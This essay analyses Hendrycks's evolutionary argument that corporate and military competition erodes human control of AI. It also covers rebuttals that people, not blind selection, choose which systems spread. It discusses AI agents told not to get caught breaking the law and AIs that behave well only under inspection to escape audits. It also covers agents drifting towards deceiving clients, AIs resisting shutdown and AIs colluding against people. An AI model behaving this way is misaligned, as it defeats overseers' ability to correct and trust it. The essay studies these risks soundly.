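# Selection arguments about corporate and military AI races

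## The claim that competition wears away human control

Proponents of selection arguments about AI races hold that competition rewards companies and states that hand more decisions to AI systems and supervise those systems less. Human control then shrinks, they argue, although hardly anyone involved wants it to. They apply reasoning from evolutionary biology to both businesses and armed forces.

Suppose the staff of an advertising company read every advertisement its AI system writes before publication. A rival company stops reading its own, so it launches campaigns sooner and pays fewer people. The first company loses clients and stops reading its advertisements too. Or suppose an army requires an officer to approve every retaliatory strike, while its adversary lets an AI system that can answer an attack in seconds make that decision. The army's commanders would like to keep the officer,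 but they fear an attack that destroys their forces before anyone can approve a reply, so they drop the requirement.

Both stories simplify scenarios from 2023. In Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), overseers check an AI's work carefully at first and stop after months in which nothing needed correcting. The military version comes from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which he wrote with two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit he directs. In it, officials give AI systems more and more control over retaliation, though they "would prefer a world where all countries automated less". Both scenarios are presented as hypothetical and are not evidence, but they make the mechanism easy to see. Hendrycks's overseers stop checking partly because the checks have found nothing, and a monopolist might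 stop for the same reason, so some of the loss of control does not depend on competition. In the military story, officials give up control almost entirely because they fear the adversary.

### Oversight, control and selection pressure

Oversight is people's ability to understand, check, stop and correct what an AI system does. These abilities can decline separately. Hendrycks thinks that understanding has been declining for decades. Programmers could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and the reasons for its moves are much harder to work out. He blames the competition to build the most impressive models, though a laboratory without rivals would also have had reason to switch to the method that played better chess. Stopping a system becomes hard once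 it helps to run something like a power grid, because few operators will accept the consequences of switching it off.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or withdraw the AI systems that decide important matters. An advertising company that delegates its readers' work to AI gives up a check, but it keeps control if it could rehire them next month. According to the selection argument, delegation leads to loss of control because competition also discourages rehiring. A company that rehires its readers falls behind again, so nobody does it, and skills fade in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore describe a gradual slide into dependence, without a violent takeover.

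A corporate race is competition between companies to build, sell or adopt AI first, so the advertising company is in the race even though it builds no AI. A military race is competition between states to build or field AI for war, intelligence and command.

Selection pressure is how much a trait affects the rate at which its bearers survive and spread, or at which others copy them. In the two opening stories, the trait is the practice of working without a human check, and its bearers are organisations. Hendrycks mostly treats AI systems as the bearers. He compares them by their side constraints, meaning limits on how an AI may pursue its goal. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it. The second will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable and goes unnoticed, and its success will lead companies to make more like it. Hendrycks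 bases this argument on the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, retention and differential fitness. The organisational and technical versions reinforce each other, since a company that has stopped checking will struggle to notice which kind of AI it owns.

### Why sensible choices end badly

In a collective-action problem, actors who each choose sensibly all end up worse off. Overfishing is the standard example. Each fisher gains by catching more, and one boat's restraint would hardly change the fish population, so the fish disappear although no fisher wanted that. Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, call such situations bad Nash equilibria, meaning that no actor can do better by changing course alone.

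Hendrycks describes a hypothetical war in which decision-makers see a 10% chance of losing control of their AI systems if they give the systems more autonomy, and a 100% chance of losing the war if they don't and the enemy does. He thinks rational actors may take the 10% risk.

To illustrate the trap, suppose two equal armies each choose whether to keep or drop a human check. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one drops the check, it wins. Each army that drops the check adds an independent 10% chance of a loss of control that ruins both sides. Defeat and loss of control each count as a loss of 100. Only the 10% chance and the certain defeat of an army that alone keeps the check come from Hendrycks; the other assumptions are simplifications. The table gives one army's expected loss.

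| | Enemy keeps its check | Enemy drops its check |
|---|---|---|
| Army keeps its check | 50 | 100 |
| Army drops its check | 10 | 59.5 |

The last figure combines a 19% chance that at least one side's systems escape control (a loss of 19) with even odds of defeat in the remaining 81% of cases (a loss of 40.5). By dropping its check, the army expects to lose 10 instead of 50 if the enemy keeps its own check, and 59.5 instead of 100 if the enemy drops it. The enemy's commanders can make the same calculation, so both sides drop the check and each expects to lose 59.5, compared with 50 if both had kept it.

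The result depends heavily on how bad the commanders think each outcome is. If they counted loss of control as six times as bad as defeat, keeping the check would be the better choice even against an enemy that had dropped its own. Much of the argument's force therefore comes from Hendrycks's passing remark that people fighting a war often see it as a struggle for existence. The later version is more vulnerable on this point. In it, Hendrycks and colleagues set a 10% chance of human extinction against a 99% chance of losing a war, and again suggest that rational actors may accept the gamble. Defeat seldom kills a whole population, while extinction would kill everyone, including the leaders' own people. A leader who considered this could easily rate extinction more than six times as bad. Leaders would still have reason to drop the check if they saw defeat as the end of everything, or if they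 thought the danger of losing control was small. If they put that danger at 1% instead of 10%, loss of control would have to be about fifty times as bad as defeat for keeping the check to be the better choice.

A company that loses to its competitors may go bankrupt, which is a much smaller loss than defeat in war. But most of the harm from a loss of control would fall on people outside the company, so its managers may give that harm little weight when they decide whether to keep a human check.

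### Two neighbouring claims

Writers on AI risk make two other claims that are easily confused with this one. The first is that a flaw in how developers train an AI leaves it with goals they did not intend, and it then seeks power because power helps with almost any goal. The standard example is an AI set to make paperclips that tries to take over the world to make more of them. Hendrycks contrasts his own position with this kind of view in a table. He says AI systems can be selfish "with or without intent", where a selfish trait is one that spreads an AI's information or influence at human expense. An AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless is selfish in this sense even if it has no concept of a person. Hendrycks somewhat caricatures the other side by saying it believes the only AI that matters is in the top laboratory's server room, but the two positions do describe different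 mechanisms.

Flawed training and competition are separate sources of risk, so removing one leaves the other in place. If training worked perfectly and every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, two rival armies would still drop their human checks, because each owner would still be afraid of the other. Hendrycks argues at length that steering each AI is not the same as steering the whole system they make up. If there were only one laboratory, with no competitors, selection between rival products would mostly vanish, but a training flaw would be as dangerous as before. Hendrycks's own optimistic story, about a fictional laboratory called OpenMind, needs both problems to be solved. Its researchers have worked out how to make AI benevolent, and they sell it cheaply enough that others have little reason to build their own.

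The other related claim is that malicious people will use AI to do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a separate source of risk and begin their discussion with the cult that released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The selection claim doesn't require anyone to want a catastrophe, only people who would rather not lose. Some cases fall in between, such as the less responsible corporations in Hendrycks's scenario that tell their AI not to get caught. Their managers may not want to hurt anybody, but they have knowingly chosen a tool that will break the law when that is profitable.

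### Where the idea comes from

The reasoning is older than the current AI industry. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom feared that if future minds competed without restraint, those devoted wholly to work and reproduction would crowd out those that spent time on the things people value. He argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) named the general pattern Moloch, after the ancient god of child sacrifice. In his account, a competition offers people the chance to give up something they value for an advantage. Those who take it prosper and the others die out, until everyone has lost the thing they gave up and stands about where they stood before. *Notes on Moloch*, a reader's summary of the essay, counts ten examples, including ruthless markets and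 arms races. Two AI researchers, El and Zou, later borrowed the name for a paper, as the Language Log post *"Moloch's bargain"?* pointed out. Hendrycks (2023) narrowed the idea to AI agents as the competing population, with companies and armed forces doing much of the choosing. He cites other work by Bostrom but neither of these two essays, so although the ideas are related, he may not have drawn on the essays directly.

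Alexander's critics found him too gloomy. The blogger Nintil, in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objected that he seems to assume wholly selfish people, and that making them 95% selfish would go a long way towards a better outcome. That may save the fishery, but it does much less for the two armies in the table above. If each gave the enemy's losses 5% of the weight of its own, both would still drop the check, and would keep it only once that weight reached about 80%. States at war do not usually care that much about each other. Competing companies may not either, but a common government can impose one rule on all of them, which is one reason to doubt that business and war are the same case.

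### Three possible answers

Hendrycks names competition, "be it economic or national", as the driving force, and he warns of economic and international competition together in his closing sentence. This pairing raises the question of whether his argument still distinguishes civilian from military races.

On the same-pressure reading, corporate and military racing are instances of one process, and the line between them matters little. The best support for this reading comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe the two races separately and then recast both as one evolutionary trend. If the reading is right, similar remedies should work for both races, and evidence about companies should be useful for understanding armies.

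The sharpest-case reading accepts the general process and adds that it is strongest or most dangerous in military competition. The process can be most dangerous there without being strongest, since an army might give up its checks more slowly than an advertising company but do far more damage when it gives one up. Hendrycks gives this reading some support by using war as his example of leaders who knowingly accept a chance of catastrophe. People who hold this reading would put agreements between states ahead of rules for companies.

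The two races may also differ in kind but drive each other. Hendrycks reports that companies worldwide invested $93.5 billion in AI in 2021, while the Pentagon spent about $1.3 billion a year on AI research and the Chinese military $1.6 billion. Total investment and research budgets aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that armed forces will adapt much of what companies build. A government that fears a foreign rival also has a reason to be lenient with its own AI companies. If so, a state could have the power to stop its companies from racing but decline to use it because it is racing other states.

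## The evolutionary argument, premise by premise

Some steps of the selection argument may hold for companies and fail for armies, so each step needs separate attention. Hendrycks builds his 2023 paper on two claims: natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour, and natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) added the conclusion as a third step, that future AI agents will have selfish tendencies. These claims contain smaller ones, and the argument is easier to judge as six statements:

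1. AI systems vary.
2. Later AI systems resemble earlier ones.
3. Some AI systems spread faster than others.
4. Competition weakens the safety measures that people use to control which systems spread.
5. Selection tends to favour selfish traits.
6. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

Statements 1 to 3 are the three conditions Lewontin set out in 1970, which refer to neither genes nor living things. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) similarly describe natural selection as a process that can run in any material once some minimal conditions hold. Hendrycks applies Lewontin's conditions to ten kinds of thing, including languages, musical genres and car designs. Meeting the conditions cannot be enough to make something dangerous, since people do not fear the evolution of car designs. Hendrycks agrees, and he points out that cars do not act on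 their own, whereas AI agents might come to compete with people and manage without them.

### Premises 1 and 2: variation and retention

Hendrycks expects many AI systems to exist side by side, because he doubts that a single one will go overnight from being incompetent to mastering everything. Buyers have different needs, and groups of models usually predict more accurately than any one model, so owners have a reason to keep several. AI systems will almost certainly differ in some respects, but selection on a trait requires differences in that trait. If every developer built in the same limit on law-breaking, perhaps because a regulator demanded it, their systems could still differ in price, speed and style, but selection could not act on law-breaking.

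Retention is a weaker condition than biological inheritance. Hendrycks argues that, for retention, the mathematics of selection requires only that each version resemble the one before it. A developer can meet this condition by adapting an old model, training a new one on the old one's output, or starting over with the same architecture and data.

In his appendix, however, he gives a stricter version that follows the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. It requires that variation persist "without developmental bias", which means that nothing systematically pushes each new version away from its predecessor in one direction. Developers create such a bias when they retrain a model to remove a bad habit. The stricter conditions are sufficient for selection but not necessary, so breaking one of them does not rule selection out, though it does give people a way to work against it.

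Retention could also weaken if AI systems begin to design their own successors. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) notes that genetic mutations are small and random, while an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. He therefore models AI evolution as a branching tree of programs in which no program ever recurs. In his simplest case, each program designs exactly one successor, and fitness can fall in every generation because there are no alternatives to select from. Fitness climbs to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and if every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which produces only copies of itself. Developers who keep their earlier models available may come close to meeting the second condition.

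### Premise 3: differential fitness

Hendrycks's main illustration of differential fitness is web browsers. Microsoft's monopoly protected Internet Explorer for years, since some websites required it and users could not remove it. It became slow and incompatible with newer websites, and people switched to Google's Chrome. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome was fitter mostly because it served its users better, so in this example fitness and human benefit rose together.

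Hendrycks thinks an AI might spread without being more useful than others, either because it appears useful when it is not or because its owner cannot easily do without it. He imagines one AI that its owner can switch off at once and another that the owner has built into daily operations. Owners will switch off the first kind more often, so the second will become more common even if it works no better.

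He also compares AI systems with people. Microprocessors run at least a million times faster than human neurons, so he suggests that a second of thought for a person could correspond to 11 days for an AI. This comparison supports the paper's title, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, but it doesn't show which AI systems will outcompete the others, since a scrupulously honest one could also replace human workers.

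At present, most of the selection happens before any customer is involved. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues (2025) call training, in which developers adjust a model step by step towards a chosen objective, the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. They suggest that selection after release, in which developers and users discard and replace agents according to their performance, could matter more in future. Hendrycks's argument is mostly about this later stage.

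Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a small version of that stage in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. In each run, 20 AI agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was an altered copy of a successful agent's. The agents never learned the payment rules or received any feedback, so they could not plan around the rules.

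In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round, the average at the start, would go bankrupt in its fifth round. Average use fell to 160 tokens a round, and accuracy fell to 10%. The surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". In 8 of the 10 runs of this market, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

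Accuracy fell in the second market even though the market did not charge for it. The model needs to write out its working to get these sums right, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Biologists call such linked characteristics correlated traits. In a control that removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, a change that was not statistically significant with ten runs. Random alteration of the prompts therefore does not explain the fall in accuracy.

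The experiment shows that Lewontin's conditions can produce a harmful trait that nobody wants and no agent intends. But its designers created those conditions themselves, and in the market that went wrong, customers paid for answers without checking them. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents would be less likely to succeed where customers verify the work.

### The Price equation

Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, as the formal basis for all three conditions. The equation splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to change in transmission:

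$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here z is the value of the trait, w is fitness, and a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance Cov(w, z) measures how much the trait and fitness vary together. If bearers of the trait spread faster than others, the covariance is positive and selection makes the trait more common. In the last term, Δz is the difference in trait value between an individual and its successors, so the term captures any change in the trait as it is passed on. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the same relation with both sides multiplied by average fitness.

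Hendrycks's side-constraint example shows how the terms work. Suppose companies use 100 copies of an AI agent instructed "never break the law" and 100 copies of another instructed "don't get caught". Deployments of the law-abiding agent grow by 10% a period and those of the other by 30%, rates invented for illustration. Let z be 1 for the "don't get caught" agent and 0 for the law-abiding one. The average of z is then the "don't get caught" agent's share of the population, which starts at 50%.

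Fitness (w) is 1.1 for the law-abiding agent and 1.3 for the "don't get caught" agent, so the average is 1.2. The covariance of w and z is the average of their product, 0.65, minus the product of their averages, 0.6, which leaves 0.05. Dividing by 1.2 gives about 0.042, so the share of the "don't get caught" agent rises from 50% to 54.2%. Counting gives the same result, since there are now 110 law-abiding agents and 130 of the others, and 130 is 54.2% of 240. The transmission term is zero because every new copy keeps its original instruction.

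After ten periods at the same rates, there are about 259 law-abiding agents and 1,379 rivals, so the rivals hold about 84% of the total. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) warns that applying the Price equation repeatedly generally requires knowing the full distribution of the trait, because the equation deals only in averages. With only two kinds of agent, the rivals' share gives the full distribution, so the ten-period figure is sound as long as the growth rates stay constant, though in a real market they would change.

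Now suppose that each period, auditors find a fraction of the "don't get caught" agents and change their instruction to "never break the law". If they convert 10 of the 130, or 7.7%, there are 120 of each kind and the share returns to 50%. In the equation, selection adds 4.2 percentage points and transmission subtracts 4.2. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes how these two forces often push a biological trait in opposite directions until they balance.

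If auditors keep converting the same fraction in every period, the share settles at a level that depends on that fraction:

| Fraction converted each period | Long-run share of "don't get caught" agents |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 67.5% |
| 7.7% | 50% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 15.4% or more | 0% |

Lewontin's conditions hold in every row, including the last, where the law-abiding agent takes over completely. They therefore show that selection exists, but not whether it prevails. A stable share of 7.7% is only partly reassuring, because the number of "don't get caught" agents still grows by 20% a period and is six times as large after ten periods. That growth matters if the harm depends on their number rather than their proportion.

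The rest of Hendrycks's argument is about these two forces. His premise about competition amounts to a prediction that the conversion rate will fall, and his premise about selfishness implies that the growth gap will favour the agent people would rather not have.

### Premise 4: competition weakens safety measures

Hendrycks's main evidence that competition erodes human control is the move from rule-based symbolic AI to deep learning, in which programs learn from data or practice. Deep Blue, a symbolic system, searched 200 million chess moves a second, and engineers could inspect its components one at a time. AlphaZero, a deep learning system, could beat typical human players after two hours of practice. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had extracted instructions for making a bomb. Hendrycks observes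 that researchers once talked about "designing" AI and now talk about "steering" it.

The usefulness of deep learning explains most of this history. This could be called selection, since usefulness is what made deep learning fit, but the same is true of every technology that replaced a worse one. Hendrycks needs the stronger claim that developers who valued transparency gave it up because their rivals would otherwise have overtaken them. His account of the change doesn't include a laboratory that preferred the inspectable method and either lost ground or switched against its own judgement, which would be evidence for this claim.

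Hendrycks also mentions that a symbolic program could hardly have written a speech in the style of Barack Obama, as a language model can. This counts against his argument, because the builders of language models had no inspectable alternative that did the same job, and so could not have abandoned one. Chess offers a real trade, since Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, and AlphaZero's developers accepted a less transparent program to get a stronger one. But a chess program that its makers cannot explain endangers nobody, so they had no safety reason to hesitate. They lost some understanding of how their program worked but could still test, stop and replace it.

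The evidence better fits a more modest reading, in which nobody wanted opacity and it spread because the methods that worked best happened to be opaque. Wrong answers came with short ones in a similar way in the market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated. Selection did reduce oversight, but a laboratory without rivals would have suffered the same loss.

Hendrycks also supports the premise by predicting that some developers will take shortcuts on safety whatever the others do, and that once people depend on a system, they cannot easily replace it. He does not regard human choice as a separate check on this process, since he thinks competition largely dictates what people choose.

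Another of Hendrycks's examples, commercial aviation, shows that the prediction need not come true. Airlines and aircraft makers compete hard, yet the US Federal Aviation Administration approves every new design before it enters service, and Hendrycks reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years. In terms of the worked example, a regulator kept the conversion rate high despite competition. Hendrycks adds that aviation regulators learned from crashes, and he wants AI rules in place before disasters happen.

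### Premise 5: selection favours selfish traits

Hendrycks's evidence that selection produces selfishness begins with animals. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow will eat it. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males because a lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate, and biologists attribute about a quarter of cub deaths to this. Hendrycks argues that such behaviour spreads because it helps the animals reproduce, even though none of them is malicious.

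For AI, Hendrycks relies on the advantage of having fewer limits. A business that can steal trade secrets or deceive regulators will outperform one that refuses to, and the same should hold for AI agents. His magazine essay *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023) adds that the misconduct must be highly lucrative and difficult to detect. If the authorities caught and shut down 15.4% of the "don't get caught" agents each period, those agents' growth would fall from 30% to about 10%, the same as that of the law-abiding ones. With stricter enforcement, the law-abiding agents would spread faster. Even without enforcement, if the less scrupulous agents grew at 12% rather than 30%, they would make up only about 54.5% of the population after ten periods, starting from equal numbers.

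Hendrycks illustrates a weakness of enforcement with Volkswagen, which installed software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. An AI that behaved well only under inspection would escape correction in the same way. Suppose 1% of the "don't get caught" agents can do this. Auditors convert 7.7% of the others each period but none of these, so the concealed agents outnumber the detectable ones after 58 periods. The audits make the population look honest for a while, but eventually favour the agents that are best at passing them. I think this is the most persuasive part of the premise, because it holds even when people try hard to correct their systems.

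Harris reaches a similar result mathematically. In his model, people decide how much computing power each AI's descendants receive. If deceiving human evaluators gets an AI's descendants more computing power than its capability alone would, selection increases both capability and deception. He suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks, where there is no human judge to deceive.

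Recent experiments support the same conclusion, with some exceptions. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents compete for contracts across 50 scenarios and revise their own strategies after each round. Agents without special guidance drifted towards deceiving clients, even where honest bids could still succeed. But the agents knew they were competing and rewrote their own instructions, so this is closer to learning than to selection among variants. Pilgrim and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes, who let the more successful half of a group of agents advise the next generation in a game about giving. Under this selection for success, agents built on one model became more generous over ten generations, agents built on another became less so, and a third model showed no reliable trend.

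The definition of selfishness is the weakest part of this premise. Hendrycks counts an AI as selfish if it takes people's jobs, if it is charming enough that its users would object to losing it, or if it helps to build other AIs that people find harder to interpret. Selection for traits like these is very plausible, since customers already pay for them. Selection for AI that deceives its owners to stay in use is much less certain, and this kind of selfishness makes the conclusion alarming. Hendrycks separates the two in his appendix, where he writes that seeking power, preserving oneself and colluding with others can all reduce fitness in some circumstances, so a selfish AI need not do any of them.

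### Why cooperation might not protect people

Evolution also produces generosity. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving the colony. Hendrycks concludes that the mechanisms behind such behaviour would mostly lead AI systems to help one another rather than people.

Reciprocity, in which one party helps another and expects help in return, works only while both have something to offer. Hendrycks compares people's future position to that of ravens, with which humans rarely bother to cooperate. Reputation has the same limit, because an AI that doesn't need people has little reason to care what they think of it. This reasoning assumes that AI systems have already become independent. For now, as Harris stresses, people decide which programs receive computing power, so they have much to offer. Reciprocity could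 protect people while they keep that control, but competition may lead them to give it up.

Kin selection favours helping relatives because they carry copies of the same genes. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds what the helper loses. Selection therefore favours a sacrifice for a full sibling, whose relatedness is one half, only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Hendrycks reverses this inequality, but his conclusion still holds because people and AI systems have almost no relatedness, so almost no benefit would be large enough for selection to favour one helping the other. He notes that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and cows still fare badly under human control.

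*Evolutionary Pressures*, from Hendrycks's later textbook, AI Safety Book, goes further by treating information as the level at which selection acts on AI. An organism can gain by helping others that carry the same information, but a piece of information has no relatives to help. At that level, selfishness is nearly true by definition, because any information that spreads has promoted itself. This doesn't settle whether its spread harms people, since a widely copied safety rule would also be selfish in this sense.

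Group selection occurs when groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. Hendrycks points to chimpanzees, which are kind to their own troop and vicious towards others, and he expects AI systems to treat one another as their own troop. Mixed groups of people and AIs would survive this competition only if the people contributed something. People may continue to contribute for longer than he assumes, particularly where customers or courts insist on dealing with a person.

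He has more hope for mechanisms that people would have to build: better incentives in training, an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and institutions. One such institution is what he calls an AI Leviathan, a coalition of AI systems that would act against any single one that tried to dominate. He warns that the coalition could also collude against people.

### Premise 6: the most influential AIs will be selfish

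Hendrycks states his conclusion more strongly in the 2024 slides than in the paper. He writes in the paper that evolutionary forces "could" make the most influential agents selfish, but in the slides he describes some misalignment (a mismatch between an AI's behaviour and what people want) as inevitable.

He also writes that, since natural selection is certain to occur under basic conditions, the only question left is how intense it will be. He expects intense pressure if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, and if economic or international competition is fierce. This is a fair summary of the logic, but he seems to concede more than he intends, because the outcome in the worked example depends on intensity. The same selection process ends with the unscrupulous agents making up all of the population or none of it, depending on whether people correct 15.4% of them each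 period. Hendrycks gives good reasons to expect pressure towards unwanted traits, but he doesn't estimate how strong it would be or how much correction people could sustain.

The inference that common AIs will be influential needs its own support. The Price equation tracks numbers of copies, and an AI can be common without being important. Thousands of unscrupulous advertising agents might have less effect on the world than one system that manages a power grid, and people might inspect the grid system far more carefully.

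### Where armed forces appear

The evidence for all six premises is mostly about companies and their products. Hendrycks first mentions militaries in the abstract, where he names competition "among corporations and militaries" as the source of the pressure. He mentions them again when discussing variation, as a source of variety in the population, saying that militaries will want their own large AI projects for defence while corporations will want AIs that maximise profit.

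The most substantial military passage comes much later, in a section on why well-designed goals for individual AIs are not enough. It gives two examples of a collective-action problem: the hypothetical war with a 10% chance of losing control, and the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union kept nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert although neither wanted a nuclear war. No AI system in either example spreads faster than another, and nobody copies a successful variant. The commanders in the hypothetical war hand over control because they expect to lose otherwise, so the passage supports the claim that competition erodes oversight without relying on Lewontin's conditions.

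Hendrycks takes the name "AI Leviathan" from Thomas Hobbes's account of the state, but his pages on it don't discuss armies. He returns to military matters in the section on regulation, where he mentions American and Chinese military research budgets and a Russian military official's announcement in August 2022 of plans for a department to develop weapons that use AI. He uses these facts to show how little oversight exists. He then cites treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as evidence that hostile states can agree to limit risks, and refers to a Brookings Institution proposal for treaties on military AI.

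He closes by asking both corporations and nations to cooperate and remove the competitive pressure. He does not say whether they would need different remedies, but his examples, an aviation regulator for companies and treaties for states, suggest that they would.

The shorter versions of the argument focus even more on business. The summary at the end of the appendix describes companies that must rely on AI to keep up with their rivals and does not mention armed forces. In the magazine essay, Hendrycks follows a chief executive who gradually hands an AI assistant control of the inbox, the bank accounts and finally the company. He then extends "these same competitive dynamics" from companies to nations in a single sentence, without a military story.

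## Whether human choice of AI systems counts as natural selection

In the worked example, auditors could keep the "don't get caught" agents from taking over because they chose the instruction the next period's agents would carry. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their objection to Hendrycks on that kind of control. In *The Selfish Machine*, they accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this shows what the systems will be like. Dogs meet the conditions too, and people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient.

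Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He starts from Lewontin's minimal definition, which counts both dog breeding and a hard winter as selection. But his main evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from lions, parasites and other wild organisms, and nobody chose which of those would breed. That is evidence about blind selection, so it applies to AI only if the selection of AI is blind too. The criticism is fair for the wild organisms, but it doesn't apply to Hendrycks's other example, a business that steals trade secrets and outperforms an honest one. People make all the choices in that case, and the outcome is still bad.

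### Degrees of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich take their framework from Godfrey-Smith, whose stricter conditions Hendrycks uses in his appendix. Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He describes a "Darwinian space" with one dimension for each feature that makes a process more or less like the textbook case. One dimension is how faithfully parents pass on their traits, and another is how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on luck. Wild animals are near the textbook end of both. Cells multiplying inside a growing body are further from the textbook case, because their fitness does not determine which of them multiply. Most computer viruses are too, because they copy themselves without producing new variants.

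Commercial AI differs from wild animals on several of these dimensions:

| | Wild lions | Pedigree dogs | Today's AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and recombination | The same, with matings the breeder chooses | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers |
| Path of inheritance | Parents to offspring | Parents to offspring | Also sideways, between unrelated models and companies |
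| What settles which variants multiply | Survival and mating | The breeder's wishes | Decisions by developers and customers |

Boudry and Friederich think natural selection applies less well when traits pass between separate lineages. A company can borrow a rival's technique or build on a model that somebody else has released, so lines of descent mix. This weakens the comparison with animals more than it weakens the worry about selection. Bacteria also pass genes between lineages, which is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads so fast, and a company can copy a rival's profitable shortcut as easily as its safety test.

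People direct AI development in ways that nothing directs evolution in the wild. Engineers aim at particular variants, much as aircraft designers use aerodynamics instead of trying shapes at random, and people then decide which variants to keep. That decision matters more, because a dog breeder who waits for random mutations still determines what sort of dog results. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold whether or not anyone directs the process. But the more people direct it, the less we can predict from the history of wild animals and the more the result depends on what those people want, which the framework does not show to be good.

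### How a harsh market can breed docility

Domestication is selection by people who choose the traits they want, as breeders do. Biologists usually test for it by asking whether people control a population's reproduction. House cats only partly meet this test, since most choose their own mates. AI models easily meet it for now. For example, people at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5, and GPT-4 did not bring it about by competing with other models and copying itself.

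Selection under domestication can be as severe as selection in the wild. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or keep it from breeding, so aggressive dogs leave few descendants and the population grows gentler. The severity of selection therefore does not indicate which traits it favors. Similarly, AI companies could drive one another out of business and still end up selling docile systems if buyers and regulators insist on docility.

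Boudry and Friederich support this with the examples of aviation and nuclear energy, two other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and a serious failure can put one out of business. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious security lapses, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. In nuclear energy, safety standards rose, although early critics expected competition between providers to erode them. Nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy.

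Both industries had advantages that AI may lack. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor core melts, whereas the possible failures of a general-purpose AI are too varied to list. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with many uses will also face many kinds of test, with each test a pressure set by people with some foresight. The other advantage is harder to replace. Passengers die in crashes, so they have a strong reason to avoid a careless airline. A company that buys an AI to write its advertisements doesn't suffer when the advertisements mislead the public, and it may even profit. Boudry and Friederich list regulation and liability laws among the things that kept other technologies safe, but these would have to provide nearly all the protection against harm to outsiders.

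They also deny that selection becomes blind when engineers cannot see how a system works. Farmers bred crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. This sometimes went wrong, as when a potato variety became poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again. That risk seems tolerable with potatoes because farmers learn of the poison soon after someone eats one. But an AI that does harm only in rare circumstances could be in use at thousands of companies before those circumstances arose.

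Boudry and Friederich's reassurance holds only while people control how AI systems reproduce. People would lose that control if the systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied. Such systems would be feral, like animals that have escaped human control. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral AIs competing for computing time and money could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They add that very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. The process would then be less Darwinian but hardly safer for people, because the AIs would be choosing the goals.

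### Which of Hendrycks's replies survive

Hendrycks anticipated much of this in 2023. In his appendix he does not separate artificial selection from natural selection, because he thinks competition dictates most of what people choose. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development "is proceeding by natural selection". But the same reasoning would make dog breeding natural selection, since breeders who must sell their puppies also have little freedom, and their customers' tastes push them towards gentle dogs. Competition forces breeders to supply whatever sells, but what sells depends on the buyers and the rules.

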